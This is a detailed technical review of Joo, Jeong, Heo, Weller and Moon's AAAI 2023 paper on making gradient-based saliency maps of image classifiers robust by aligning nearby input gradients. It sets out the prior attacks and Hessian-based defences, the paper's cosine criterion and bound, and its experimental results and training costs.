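# Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment: the AAAI 2023 Defence by Joo, Jeong, Heo, Weller and Moon

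## Gradient-based explanations and how a small change to the input can falsify them

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) is a machine-learning paper by Sunghwan Joo, Seokhyeon Jeong, Juyeon Heo, Adrian Weller and Taesup Moon. Joo and Jeong contributed equally, and Moon is the corresponding author. The five worked at Sungkyunkwan University, Seoul National University, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. They posted a preprint in November 2022 and presented the paper at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in Washington in February 2023.

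An attacker can alter an image so slightly that nobody notices and the classifier still gives it the same label, while the explanation of that label changes completely. The paper proposes a way to train image classifiers that makes their explanations harder to falsify like this. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that fine-tuning a model can also falsify its explanations, but the 2023 method targets altered images.

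### From class scores to a saliency map

Each classifier is a neural network, a function $g$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072.

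An attribution gives each of those inputs a number for how much it mattered to the model's output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient $\nabla g_y(x)$, the vector of all $d$ partial derivatives of a single class's score, $g_y$. Each partial derivative measures how fast the score changes as one pixel value rises and the rest stay fixed, so a large entry marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the whole vector.

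A saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image. The usual method sums the absolute values over the three colour channels to get one number per pixel, then rescales these numbers to brightness values between 0 and 255. The rescaling removes the overall size of the gradient, so a viewer sees only the relative differences between pixel scores, which Joo and colleagues consider the useful part.

They test four attribution methods, all closely related to the input gradient:

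- Gradient uses the input gradient itself.
- Input×Gradient multiplies each entry of the input gradient by the matching pixel value. For a linear model this gives the exact contribution of each pixel to the score.
- Guided Backprop computes the gradient with a filter in place. At each activation function, the backward pass lets through only positive values, and only where the unit was active on the way forward.
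- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution to the unit above, and a special rule at the pixel layer allows for the limits on pixel values.

### Changing the map and keeping the label

Write $h(x)$ for the attribution of an image and $h_t$ for some other map that the attacker would like to see in its place. Input manipulation is then a search for a small change $\delta$ that solves

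$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \|h(x+\delta) - h_t\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c g_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c g_c(x).$$

$\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the input. With $p = \infty$, for example, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The side condition requires the predicted class to stay the same. In the untargeted version of the attack, the attacker has no particular map in mind and instead pushes the attribution as far as possible from the original.

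*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019) introduced the attack. It tested a pre-trained network on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images. The baseline randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8. Even this left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. Optimised perturbations disrupted the saliency maps far more, and the predicted labels never changed. In one example, the network still classified an image as a trailer truck, but the saliency map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

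*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that lets the attacker choose the resulting map. Its opening illustration is a photograph whose saliency map reads "this explanation was manipulated". The attack runs a few thousand steps of gradient descent on the image, using one term that moves the attribution towards the target and another that keeps all the class scores near their original values. On 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. No classification changed, and the median shift in the network's output was of the order of 0.001.

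*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses credit scoring to show why someone might manipulate an explanation. Where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, an applicant could alter the input to make it look as if the lender had relied on a forbidden feature, and so overturn the decision. A lender that wanted to hide a discriminatory model would instead tamper with the model itself, which is called model manipulation.

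Ghorbani and colleagues deny that these results show the attribution methods are broken, and I think the mathematics supports them. The input gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one point, and it does so correctly for both the original image and the perturbed one. If the two gradients differ wildly, the network really does behave differently at two images that look alike to a person. On this view the network needs repair, which is why the later defences intervene in training.

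### Kinks in the network

Most image classifiers of the period used the ReLU activation function, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of images into regions and is linear in each. The input gradient is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the border.

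A toy network with two pixels shows how bad the jump can be. Let the score be $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which equals the larger of the two pixel values. At (0.51, 0.49), the input gradient is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the credit. Changing each pixel by 0.02 to reach (0.49, 0.51) leaves the score at 0.51 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the second pixel.

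Real images have thousands of dimensions, which helps the attacker further. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model with a single smooth non-linearity and show that many tiny pixel changes, each with the right sign, add up to a relative change in the gradient that grows with the number of pixels. But with only one non-linearity, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so a rescaled saliency map would look the same as before. Rotating the gradient requires at least two competing directions, as in the toy network above, and a deep network has many.

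Dombrowski and colleagues explained this vulnerability geometrically in 2019. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the input gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score moves along the surface to a place where it bends sharply, because the gradient changes direction quickly there. Their theorem bounds the change in the gradient's direction by the surface's largest curvature times the distance moved along it. The curvature is infinite at a ReLU kink, so the bound is useless there.

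Softplus is a smooth stand-in for ReLU:

$$\text{Softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z}).$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps, and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus approximates ReLU and the sharper its bend. With $\beta = 3$ in the toy network, the gradients at the two points become roughly (0.515, 0.485) and (0.485, 0.515), and the two saliency maps would be hard to tell apart.

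Attackers also need Softplus. The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, so they can't use gradient descent to change the attribution. Both early attacks therefore computed the perturbation on a Softplus copy of the network, then applied it successfully to the ReLU original.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) defended against manipulation by using Softplus only when computing the attribution, leaving the trained classifier unchanged. Lowering $\beta$ to around 1 recovered the original map from a manipulated image. The smoothed attributions were also substantially more robust to an attacker who knew about the smoothing. Joo and colleagues go further and train their networks with Softplus throughout, at $\beta = 3$.

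### Defences that penalise the Hessian

Once the network is smooth, the Hessian measures how fast its gradient changes. This is the $d \times d$ matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the class score, with entries $\partial^2 g_y / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. The quantity that the defences before 2023 tried to keep small is the ℓ2 criterion, the Euclidean distance between the input gradients at two nearby points:

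$$\|\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \nabla g_y(x)\|_2.$$

The link between the two is short. Walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ and add up the changes in the gradient on the way. Each small step changes it by $H$ times that step, so

$$\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \nabla g_y(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

If the Frobenius norm of $H$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) stays below $H^*$ along the line, the ℓ2 criterion cannot exceed $H^*\|\delta\|_2$. In the toy network with $\beta = 3$, $H^*$ is 1.5 and the step between the two points has length 0.028, so the bound is 0.042. The actual distance between the two gradients is also 0.042.

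Dombrowski and colleagues turned this bound into a training method in their second paper, published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022. They added the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian $H$ at each training image to the loss. Computing this norm exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated it by drawing a random vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers, taking the product $v \cdot \nabla g_y(x)$, and differentiating that product with respect to $x$. This gives $Hv$, whose squared length equals the squared Frobenius norm on average.

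Joo and colleagues combined the penalty with two measures that need less computation, training with Softplus and weight decay. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps the network's weights small, and they proved that smaller weights lower an upper bound on the Hessian. To test the combination on CIFAR-10, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range and correlated the attributions before and after. For Gradient, the correlation rose from 0.32 in an ordinary network to 0.73 in the protected one. For LRP, it rose from 0.91 to 0.98, so the four methods differ considerably in fragility. These figures are for random noise, which is an easier test than an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

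Smooth Surface Regularization, from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020), penalises the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead of its Frobenius norm. This eigenvalue measures how fast the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest, whereas the Frobenius norm counts all directions. Wang and colleagues also wanted to keep ReLU, but the class scores of a ReLU network have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so they used the Hessian of the training loss. The softmax makes this loss curved, and its Hessian has a closed-form approximation.

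Wang and colleagues tested their networks against optimised attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The networks beat ordinarily trained ones on nearly every measure and roughly matched networks trained to resist attacks on the label. A rival method that trained directly for stable attributions did better still, but it took much longer to train and reduced accuracy substantially. Joo and colleagues point out, though, that switching to the loss does not remove the points where a ReLU network has no derivative.

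The bound requires a small Hessian along the whole path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, but these penalties are applied only at the training images. The difference hardly matters for very small perturbations, while for larger ones the penalties make a stable gradient more likely without guaranteeing it.

These methods were standard when Joo and colleagues wrote. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which came out within weeks of their preprint, includes weight decay, Softplus, the estimated Hessian and Smooth Surface Regularization among its baselines. It also tests the exact Hessian, but only on three tabular datasets, because computing it is usually infeasible. Another weakness of the Hessian penalties is that a network can satisfy them by shrinking its gradients without bringing their directions any closer together, and this became the starting point of the 2023 paper.

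## The training objective: aligning the direction of nearby gradients

A saliency map does not show the gradient's length, so two gradients that point the same way produce the same map even if one is a hundred times longer. The attacker usually rescales the attributions too, because the target map contains only zeros and ones while raw attributions vary widely in size. Joo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to keep the gradient's direction stable, and that the ℓ2 criterion measures this poorly.

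### Scaling the last layer

Suppose two networks $f$ and $g$ have input gradients that point the same way at every image and for every class:

$$\frac{\nabla f_y(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)\|_2} = \frac{\nabla g_y(x)}{\|\nabla g_y(x)\|_2} \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Their gradient saliency maps are identical. A criterion is normalisation invariant if it has the same value for any two such networks.

The ℓ2 criterion fails this test, and the proof is short. The last layer of a typical classifier is fully connected, which means that each class score is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Multiply all these weights and constants by some $\alpha > 0$. Every score is now $\alpha$ times what it was, so the highest score is still the highest and the prediction stays the same. The input gradient becomes $\alpha \nabla g_y(x)$, which has the old direction. But

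$$\|\alpha\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \alpha\nabla g_y(x)\|_2 = \alpha\,\|\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \nabla g_y(x)\|_2,$$

so the ℓ2 criterion has changed by a factor of $\alpha$. This is Lemma 3 of the paper.

The lemma relies only on the last layer, which comes after the final activation function, so it covers Softplus networks as well as ReLU ones. Joo and colleagues add that scaling any single layer of a ReLU network has the same effect, because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha\max(0, z)$. Strictly, this second claim holds only if the later layers have no bias terms.

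For example, the two-pixel ReLU network had gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) on either side of its kink, which are 1.41 apart. Multiplying the network's scores by 0.01 reduces that distance to 0.014, an apparent improvement of 99%. But one saliency map still assigns all the importance to the first pixel, and the other assigns it all to the second.

### The cosine criterion and its bound

The replacement compares only the angle between the two gradients:

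$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\nabla g_y(x+\delta)\cdot\nabla g_y(x)}{\|\nabla g_y(x+\delta)\|_2\,\|\nabla g_y(x)\|_2}\right).$$

The cosine criterion is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. In the example it is 0.5 before and after the scaling, because dividing by the gradients' lengths removes any common factor. The criterion is slightly stricter than the usual saliency map requires. That map uses absolute values, so reversing the whole gradient would raise the criterion to 1 without changing the map.

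Theorem 6 of the paper relates the new criterion to the Hessian. For a twice differentiable score and a small step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of a unit vector $\hat\delta$,

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\epsilon\hat\delta) \le \frac{\epsilon\,\|H(x)\|_F + O(\epsilon^2)}{\|\nabla g(x+\epsilon\hat\delta)\|_2}.$$

To derive it, write $v$ for the gradient at $x$, $u$ for the gradient at the nearby point, and $r = u - v$ for the change. Let $e$ be the unit vector along $v$. Then

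$$2\,\Gamma^{\cos} = 1 - \frac{u\cdot e}{\|u\|_2} = \frac{\|u\|_2 - u\cdot e}{\|u\|_2}.$$

The triangle inequality gives $\|u\|_2 \le \|v\|_2 + \|r\|_2$, and $u\cdot e = \|v\|_2 + r\cdot e$, so the numerator is at most $\|r\|_2 - r\cdot e \le 2\|r\|_2$. Halving both sides gives $\Gamma^{\cos} \le \|r\|_2/\|u\|_2$. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives $r = \epsilon H(x)\hat\delta + O(\epsilon^2)$, and the length of $H(x)\hat\delta$ is at most the Frobenius norm of $H(x)$.

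The denominator matters because scaling the last layer by $\alpha$ multiplies the Hessian and the gradient by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A defence that penalises only the Hessian can therefore reduce its penalty greatly without changing the bound on the angle.

The bound is loose when the angle is small. For the two-pixel network with Softplus at $\beta = 3$, its leading term is about 0.06, while the actual cosine criterion is 0.0009. Expanding the squares gives an exact formula:

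$$\Gamma^{\cos} = \frac{\|u-v\|_2^2 - (\|u\|_2-\|v\|_2)^2}{4\,\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2} \le \frac{\|u-v\|_2^2}{4\,\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side here is 0.0009, which matches the true value. The conclusion about scaling still holds, because this version also depends on the change in the gradient relative to its length. On small CIFAR-10 networks, Joo and colleagues plotted a slightly tighter form of their bound beside the measured cosine criterion and found the two well aligned.

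Later research on robustness guarantees uses similar tools. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) bounds how far an attack can move an attribution, in both Euclidean and cosine distance. When the attacker's budget is a Euclidean distance, the method starts from the same first-order Taylor expansion. When the budget is a limit on each pixel, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so the method solves relaxed versions of the problem. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also uses cosine similarity, but for attributions averaged over uniform noise.

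### Whether training takes the shortcut

Lemma 3 shows that a network could lower the ℓ2 criterion by scaling, but the paper's illustration doesn't settle the empirical question of whether trained networks do so.

Joo and colleagues trained four two-layer networks on a synthetic two-class dataset and compared the gradients at two nearby points close to the decision boundary. In the ReLU network, the gradient changes direction sharply between the points because of a kink. The second network uses Softplus, which makes the change less sharp. The third also uses Softplus but adds a maximum-entropy penalty to the loss. Its two gradients are close in ℓ2 distance but have very low cosine similarity, because they became shorter without becoming better aligned. The fourth network was trained with the new objective, and its gradients are both close and aligned.

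The third network is meant to show what is wrong with the Hessian defences, but Joo and colleagues trained it with a maximum-entropy penalty instead of a Hessian penalty. This penalty rewards uncertain predictions, and the direct way to make a prediction less certain is to shrink the scores, so one would expect short, misaligned gradients. They chose it because maximum-entropy training is known to favour wide minima, where the Hessian with respect to the network's weights is small. However, the earlier defences penalise a different matrix, the Hessian with respect to the input.

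More recent theory does connect the two. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that ordinary training with a larger learning rate settles in flatter regions of weight space, and that this lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Their proof assumes training close to convergence and a further condition on how the layers respond to the learning rate. Their result makes the third toy network a better stand-in for a low-curvature network than it first appears. But they still treat the input Hessian as a direct measure of attribution robustness, the assumption that Theorem 6 undermines. Lemma 3 doesn't carry over to their setting unchanged, though, because they take gradients of log-probabilities. Scaling the last layer alters the probabilities, so it can change the direction of those gradients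 as well as their length.

The other difficulty for the scaling argument is the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the true class leads each of nine others by 5 points, its probability is 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. Multiplying all the scores by 0.01 reduces the lead to 0.05 and the probability to 0.10, and raises the loss to 2.26, close to the value for pure guessing. Accuracy doesn't change, but training minimises the loss, so it would not shrink the scores this much for a modest reduction in the penalty.

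Milder scaling adds little to the loss of a confident network. With a lead of 10 points the loss is 0.0004, and halving every score raises it to 0.06. Halving the scores also halves the ℓ2 criterion and the Hessian norm, so with a strong enough penalty it would lower the total training objective. Part of the reduction may therefore come from scaling, and how much depends on the weight of the penalty. Scaling can't account for all of it, because training with the ℓ2 term alone improved alignment in the paper's experiments.

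### The loss and one training step

The final objective keeps the ℓ2 criterion and adds the cosine criterion to it:

$$L(x,y) = L_{CE}(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta) + \lambda_{\ell_2}\,\|\nabla g_y(x+\delta)-\nabla g_y(x)\|_2\right].$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over noise that shifts each pixel value by an independent, uniformly random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The weights $\lambda_{\cos}$ and $\lambda_{\ell_2}$ set the strength of the terms they multiply.

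The training objective keeps the ℓ2 criterion, despite the objections to it, because the cosine criterion ignores length and so lets gradients vary greatly in size without penalty. Joo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the gradient keeps its direction throughout the noise region but shrinks almost to zero at the edge, then reverses just beyond it. The one-variable score $z - z^2/2$ behaves like this. Its gradient is $1 - z$, which is 1 at $z = 0$ and 0.01 at $z = 0.99$. The cosine criterion between those points is 0, a perfect value. At $z = 1.01$ the gradient is $-0.01$ and the criterion jumps to 1. The ℓ2 criterion reveals the change before the reversal, since it is already 0.99 at $z = 0.99$.

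For this reason, Joo and colleagues expected the ℓ2 term to make training more stable. They also found that a large weight on the cosine term can ruin the attributions. Shrinking the gradients still lowers the combined loss through the ℓ2 term, but shrinking alone no longer removes the whole penalty.

One training step runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the network (128 in the paper's experiments) and compute the cross-entropy.
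2. Compute the input gradient of the true class's score at each clean image, and treat it as a constant from here on.
3. Draw one random perturbation for each image and compute the input gradient again at the perturbed image.
4. Compute the cosine and ℓ2 criteria between the two gradients, multiply each by its weight, and add both to the cross-entropy.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights and update them.

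The last step differentiates an input gradient with respect to the weights, so it involves mixed second derivatives in the input and the weights. It does not construct the input Hessian or estimate its norm.

The method takes two shortcuts to save time. First, it draws only one perturbation per iteration, although an accurate average over the noise would need many per image, and relies on the errors averaging out over training. Second, because of the constant in step 2, each update accounts only for the change in the gradient at the perturbed image, rather than at both points, so it no longer follows the exact slope of the loss. Joo and colleagues report that using the constant made training about 25% faster, with no significant difference in accuracy or robustness. Their published code has a switch for it, next to settings for the noise size and the two penalty weights.

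The method also works on ReLU networks, where penalizing the class score's Hessian has no effect. For a single active unit $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, the input gradient is $w$. Small changes in $x$ don't affect this gradient, but training can still change its direction by updating $w$. However, both criteria are zero unless the noise moves the image into a different linear region. The experiments avoided this problem by using Softplus throughout.

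Random noise is also a weaker training signal than an attack. Adversarial training searches at every step for the most damaging perturbation and trains on it. Joo and colleagues skip this search and describe their goal as "probable robustness" within the noise region.

### The earlier cosine penalty of Wang and Kong

Six months before the preprint by Joo and colleagues, Wang and Kong (2022) proposed training networks to keep the angle between attributions small, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. The paper appeared at NeurIPS the same year. Wang and Kong started from Kendall's rank correlation, which researchers often use to score attacks on attributions. It checks whether each pair of pixels has the same order in the attribution maps from before and after the attack. It is 1 if all pairs agree and −1 if all disagree. Gradient descent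 can't optimise it directly because it changes in jumps, so a defence needs a smooth substitute.

Wang and Kong argue that cosine similarity, unlike Euclidean-style distances, is a good measure of similarity between attributions. In one illustration, three altered attributions are at the same ℓ1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) from the original, but their rank correlations with it differ drastically. Their cosine similarities to the original follow the rank correlations.

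Wang and Kong's main theorem states that, of two altered attributions, the one with the higher cosine similarity to the original also has the higher expected rank correlation with it. The theorem assumes that attributions are non-negative and that a chain of simple changes leads from the more similar attribution to the less similar one without ever raising the cosine similarity. Each change either swaps two entries or reduces one. Wang and Kong found such a chain at least 80% of the time in simulations, but these had at most ten dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

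In individual cases, a higher cosine similarity can come with a lower rank correlation. Changing the attribution (10, 1, 2) to (10, 2, 1) gives a cosine similarity of 0.99, but one of the three pairs changes order, so the rank correlation is 0.33. Changing it to (3, 1, 2) gives a lower cosine similarity, 0.91, but a perfect rank correlation. The theorem supports cosine similarity only as a sensible guide to ranking on average.

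The penalty of Wang and Kong acts on integrated gradients rather than plain input gradients. This attribution method averages the input gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each entry by the pixel value. Their loss is

$$L(\tilde x, y) + \lambda\left(1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss of an existing adversarial training method and $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image that this method has already found. That image comes from an attack on the prediction, so even here the training doesn't search for the worst change in the attribution.

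The two papers also treat gradient length differently. Joo and colleagues add an ℓ2 term to keep the length from varying too much between neighbours. Wang and Kong want attributions to be long and rely on the adversarial loss to achieve this. Integrated gradients sum to the class score relative to the blank image, so Wang and Kong associate a longer attribution with a higher score for the true class and a prediction that is harder to overturn.

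Joo and colleagues tested their networks with a 200-step attack on the attributions. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation before and after the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. TRADES is an adversarial training method that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. The ℓ1 penalty is an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, also combined with adversarial training.

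| Training method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.188 | 0.166 |
| ℓ1 penalty on integrated gradients | 0.410 | 0.690 |
| TRADES | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| TRADES with Pearson penalty | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 0.657 | 0.694 |

The cosine penalty more than doubled the correlation that TRADES achieved on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the one dataset that both papers use, it added almost nothing, and the ℓ1 penalty did about as well despite the theoretical case against it. Adding the cosine penalty to plain adversarial training on MNIST lowered the correlation from 0.185 to 0.158. These results favour the cosine penalty overall, but they don't show that measuring the angle is always better.

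Joo and colleagues describe their method as the "first to apply cosine distance for attaining robust attribution", adding that it does so by smoothing the network's geometry and with less computation. Without those qualifications the claim is wrong, because Wang and Kong had already used the cosine for the same purpose. Joo and colleagues don't cite them.

Other parts of the idea are even older. The Pearson penalty in the table comes from a 2020 paper by Ivankay and colleagues. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean, so it too ignores overall scale. Wang and Kong object that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when an attribution's entries are nearly equal. Joo and colleagues cite Ivankay's paper but group it with methods that use ℓp distances. They also acknowledge that in 2020 Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reduced the cosine distance between gradients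 at nearby points to make predictions, rather than explanations, robust.

The method of Joo and colleagues compares plain input gradients under random noise, which takes two gradients per image and no attack. Wang and Kong's method needs an attack at every training step and several gradients along a line for each image.

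## How much robustness the method bought

On CIFAR-10, Joo and colleagues trained and tested a three-layer convolutional network, which they call LeNet, and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. On ImageNet-100, they used only ResNet18. This dataset has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class. All the networks use Softplus with $\beta = 3$, even those trained without a penalty, so the results show what each penalty adds to a network that is already smoother than a ReLU classifier.

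They compared the combined loss with five alternatives:

- Plain training uses the cross-entropy alone.
- The Hessian penalty is the estimated Frobenius norm of Dombrowski and colleagues.
- The ℓ2 penalty is the combined loss without its cosine term.
- ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanation), from Tang and colleagues in 2022, trains a network to imitate a teacher network on inputs chosen with the teacher's geometry in mind.
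- IGA (Input Gradient Alignment), from Singh and colleagues in 2020, searches for a damaging perturbation at each step and trains the input gradient to line up with the image.

ATEX and IGA have robustness results only for LeNet, because testing them on ResNet18 would have taken too much computation.

For each method, Joo and colleagues tried a grid of settings and trained with each one three times, using different random seeds. They kept the setting with the highest random perturbation similarity for Gradient, provided that it lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

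### Three measures and one attack

Random perturbation similarity compares the attribution of an image with that of a noisy copy. The main results use cosine similarity, averaged over ten noisy copies per image, with uniform noise of up to 16 per pixel (presumably on the 0 to 255 scale). For Gradient, as the paper defines it, this score equals one minus twice the average cosine criterion. The combined loss penalises the same criterion under the same kind of noise, so its networks are trained on almost exactly the quantity later used to evaluate them. A high score is therefore expected, and the other two measures are a more independent check.

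The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the original pixels in steps of 5%, beginning with those the attribution ranks highest. The insertion score is the probability the network gives the true class, averaged over all steps. A good ranking restores the object early, so the probability rises early.

Joo and colleagues introduced the adversarial insertion score to measure the effect of an attack. The attacker changes the image so that its saliency map looks like a picture frame, which barely overlaps with the object. The attack takes 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and then cuts the change back to at most 2/255 of the pixel range for ResNet18 or 4/255 for LeNet. The pixels then return in the order set by the manipulated map. If the attack has worked, the border comes back first and the probability stays low for longer.

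### The results for Gradient

The table gives the results for Gradient, with accuracy and both insertion scores in percent. The last column, added here, is the paper's insertion score minus its adversarial insertion score.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Similarity | Insertion | Adversarial insertion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Plain | 86.8 | 0.760 | 35.5 | 29.1 | 6.4 |
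| | ATEX | 88.0 | 0.771 | 35.0 | 28.9 | 6.1 |
| | IGA | 86.3 | 0.837 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 3.9 |
| | Hessian | 86.3 | 0.872 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 5.9 |
| | ℓ2 alone | 86.4 | 0.881 | 41.1 | 33.4 | 7.7 |
| | ℓ2 and cosine | 86.1 | 0.895 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Plain | 94.0 | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 | 9.1 |
| | Hessian | 93.3 | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| | ℓ2 alone | 93.3 | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 6.0 |
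| | ℓ2 and cosine | 93.0 | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet18 | Plain | 79.0 | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| | Hessian | 78.9 | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| | ℓ2 alone | 78.0 | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 | 8.8 |
| | ℓ2 and cosine | 78.0 | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 | 8.2 |

The combined loss gives the best similarity and insertion scores in all three settings, but lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a similarity of 0.724 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees between the two gradients, and 0.931 to about 21 degrees. The manipulated maps of the network trained with the combined loss score 48.9, almost as high as the untouched maps of the network trained with the ℓ2 penalty alone (49.3).

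However, most of the gain comes from the ℓ2 term. Used alone, it gives 81% to 90% of the improvement in similarity, depending on the setting, and 64% to 78% of the improvement in adversarial insertion. The similarity measure ignores the length of the gradients, so shrinking them can't explain the gain in similarity. In practice, the ℓ2 penalty mostly does turn the gradients towards each other.

The cosine term's benefit looks larger as a share of the remaining misalignment. With the ℓ2 penalty alone, ResNet18 falls short of perfect similarity by 0.092 on CIFAR-10 and 0.087 on ImageNet-100. Adding the cosine term reduces this gap by a quarter on CIFAR-10 and a third on ImageNet-100. For LeNet, the reduction is only about an eighth.

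The comparison with the Hessian penalty is uneven on ImageNet-100, where the chosen Hessian setting lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and the two gradient penalties lowered it by 1 point. A slightly stronger Hessian penalty might have given more robustness within the same accuracy limit, though the next value on the grid may have lowered accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies are close, so the comparison is fairer, and the Hessian penalty still ranks lower.

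### How much an attack still takes away

A high adversarial insertion score can mean that the attack failed, or only that the network's score was higher to begin with. The drop in score under attack partly separates these cases, and the results are more mixed. The combined loss cuts the drop from 9.1 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, but only from 10.0 to 8.2 on ImageNet-100, and on LeNet the drop grows from 6.4 to 7.5. IGA, which trains against a perturbation found by search, has a drop of 3.9 on LeNet, although its manipulated maps still score lower than those of the combined loss.

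The raw drop slightly overstates the damage to a network with a high starting score, because that score has further to fall. On LeNet, the drop is about 18% of the insertion score with plain training and 17% with the combined loss, so the attack does about the same relative damage in both cases. The combined loss reduces the drop from 22% to 8% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, and from 25% to 18% on ImageNet-100.

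Both insertion scores also depend on how confident each network is. If the true class's logit exceeds each of nine others by 5, halving all the logits lowers its probability from 0.94 to 0.58 without changing the pixel ranking. The insertion scores are therefore not normalisation invariant, the same defect the paper finds in the ℓ2 criterion.

Insertion scores are also hard to compare because partly restored images are unlike anything in the training data. A smoother network may handle missing pixels better, which would raise its insertion score even if its maps were no better. Restoring the pixels in random order would show how much of each score comes from the network rather than the map, but the paper's main results do not include this control.

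### Other attributions, and the cases where ℓ2 alone wins

The preprint has a fuller table than the conference version, including results for Guided Backprop. It covers three settings, four attributions and three measures, giving 36 comparisons between the combined loss and the ℓ2 penalty alone. The combined loss does better in 31 and ties in two.

The three comparisons it loses are all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. For LRP, the ℓ2 penalty alone has higher insertion (71.1 against 70.8) and adversarial insertion (70.3 against 69.7) scores. For Guided Backprop, the penalty alone has higher similarity (0.976 against 0.974). These margins are tiny, and the table doesn't show variation between random seeds, so it would be safer to call them draws.

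They fit a pattern, since LRP and Guided Backprop are the attributions that were already stable. Plain training gives LRP a similarity of 0.972 on that network, so the cosine term can improve it only slightly. An attack can still damage LRP maps, however. On ImageNet-100, the combined loss raises their adversarial insertion score from 35.3 to 43.3. The Hessian penalty raises it only to 38.9, but lowers the similarity of Guided Backprop maps on that dataset from 0.909 to 0.886.

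### What it costs

Joo and colleagues report the following training times as multiples of plain training:

| Method | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian penalty | 4.25 | 8.95 | 13.88 |
| IGA | 31.0 | 26.45 | not timed |
| ATEX, third step only | 2.25 | 2.22 | not timed |
| ℓ2 and cosine | 2.75 | 4.10 | 4.94 |

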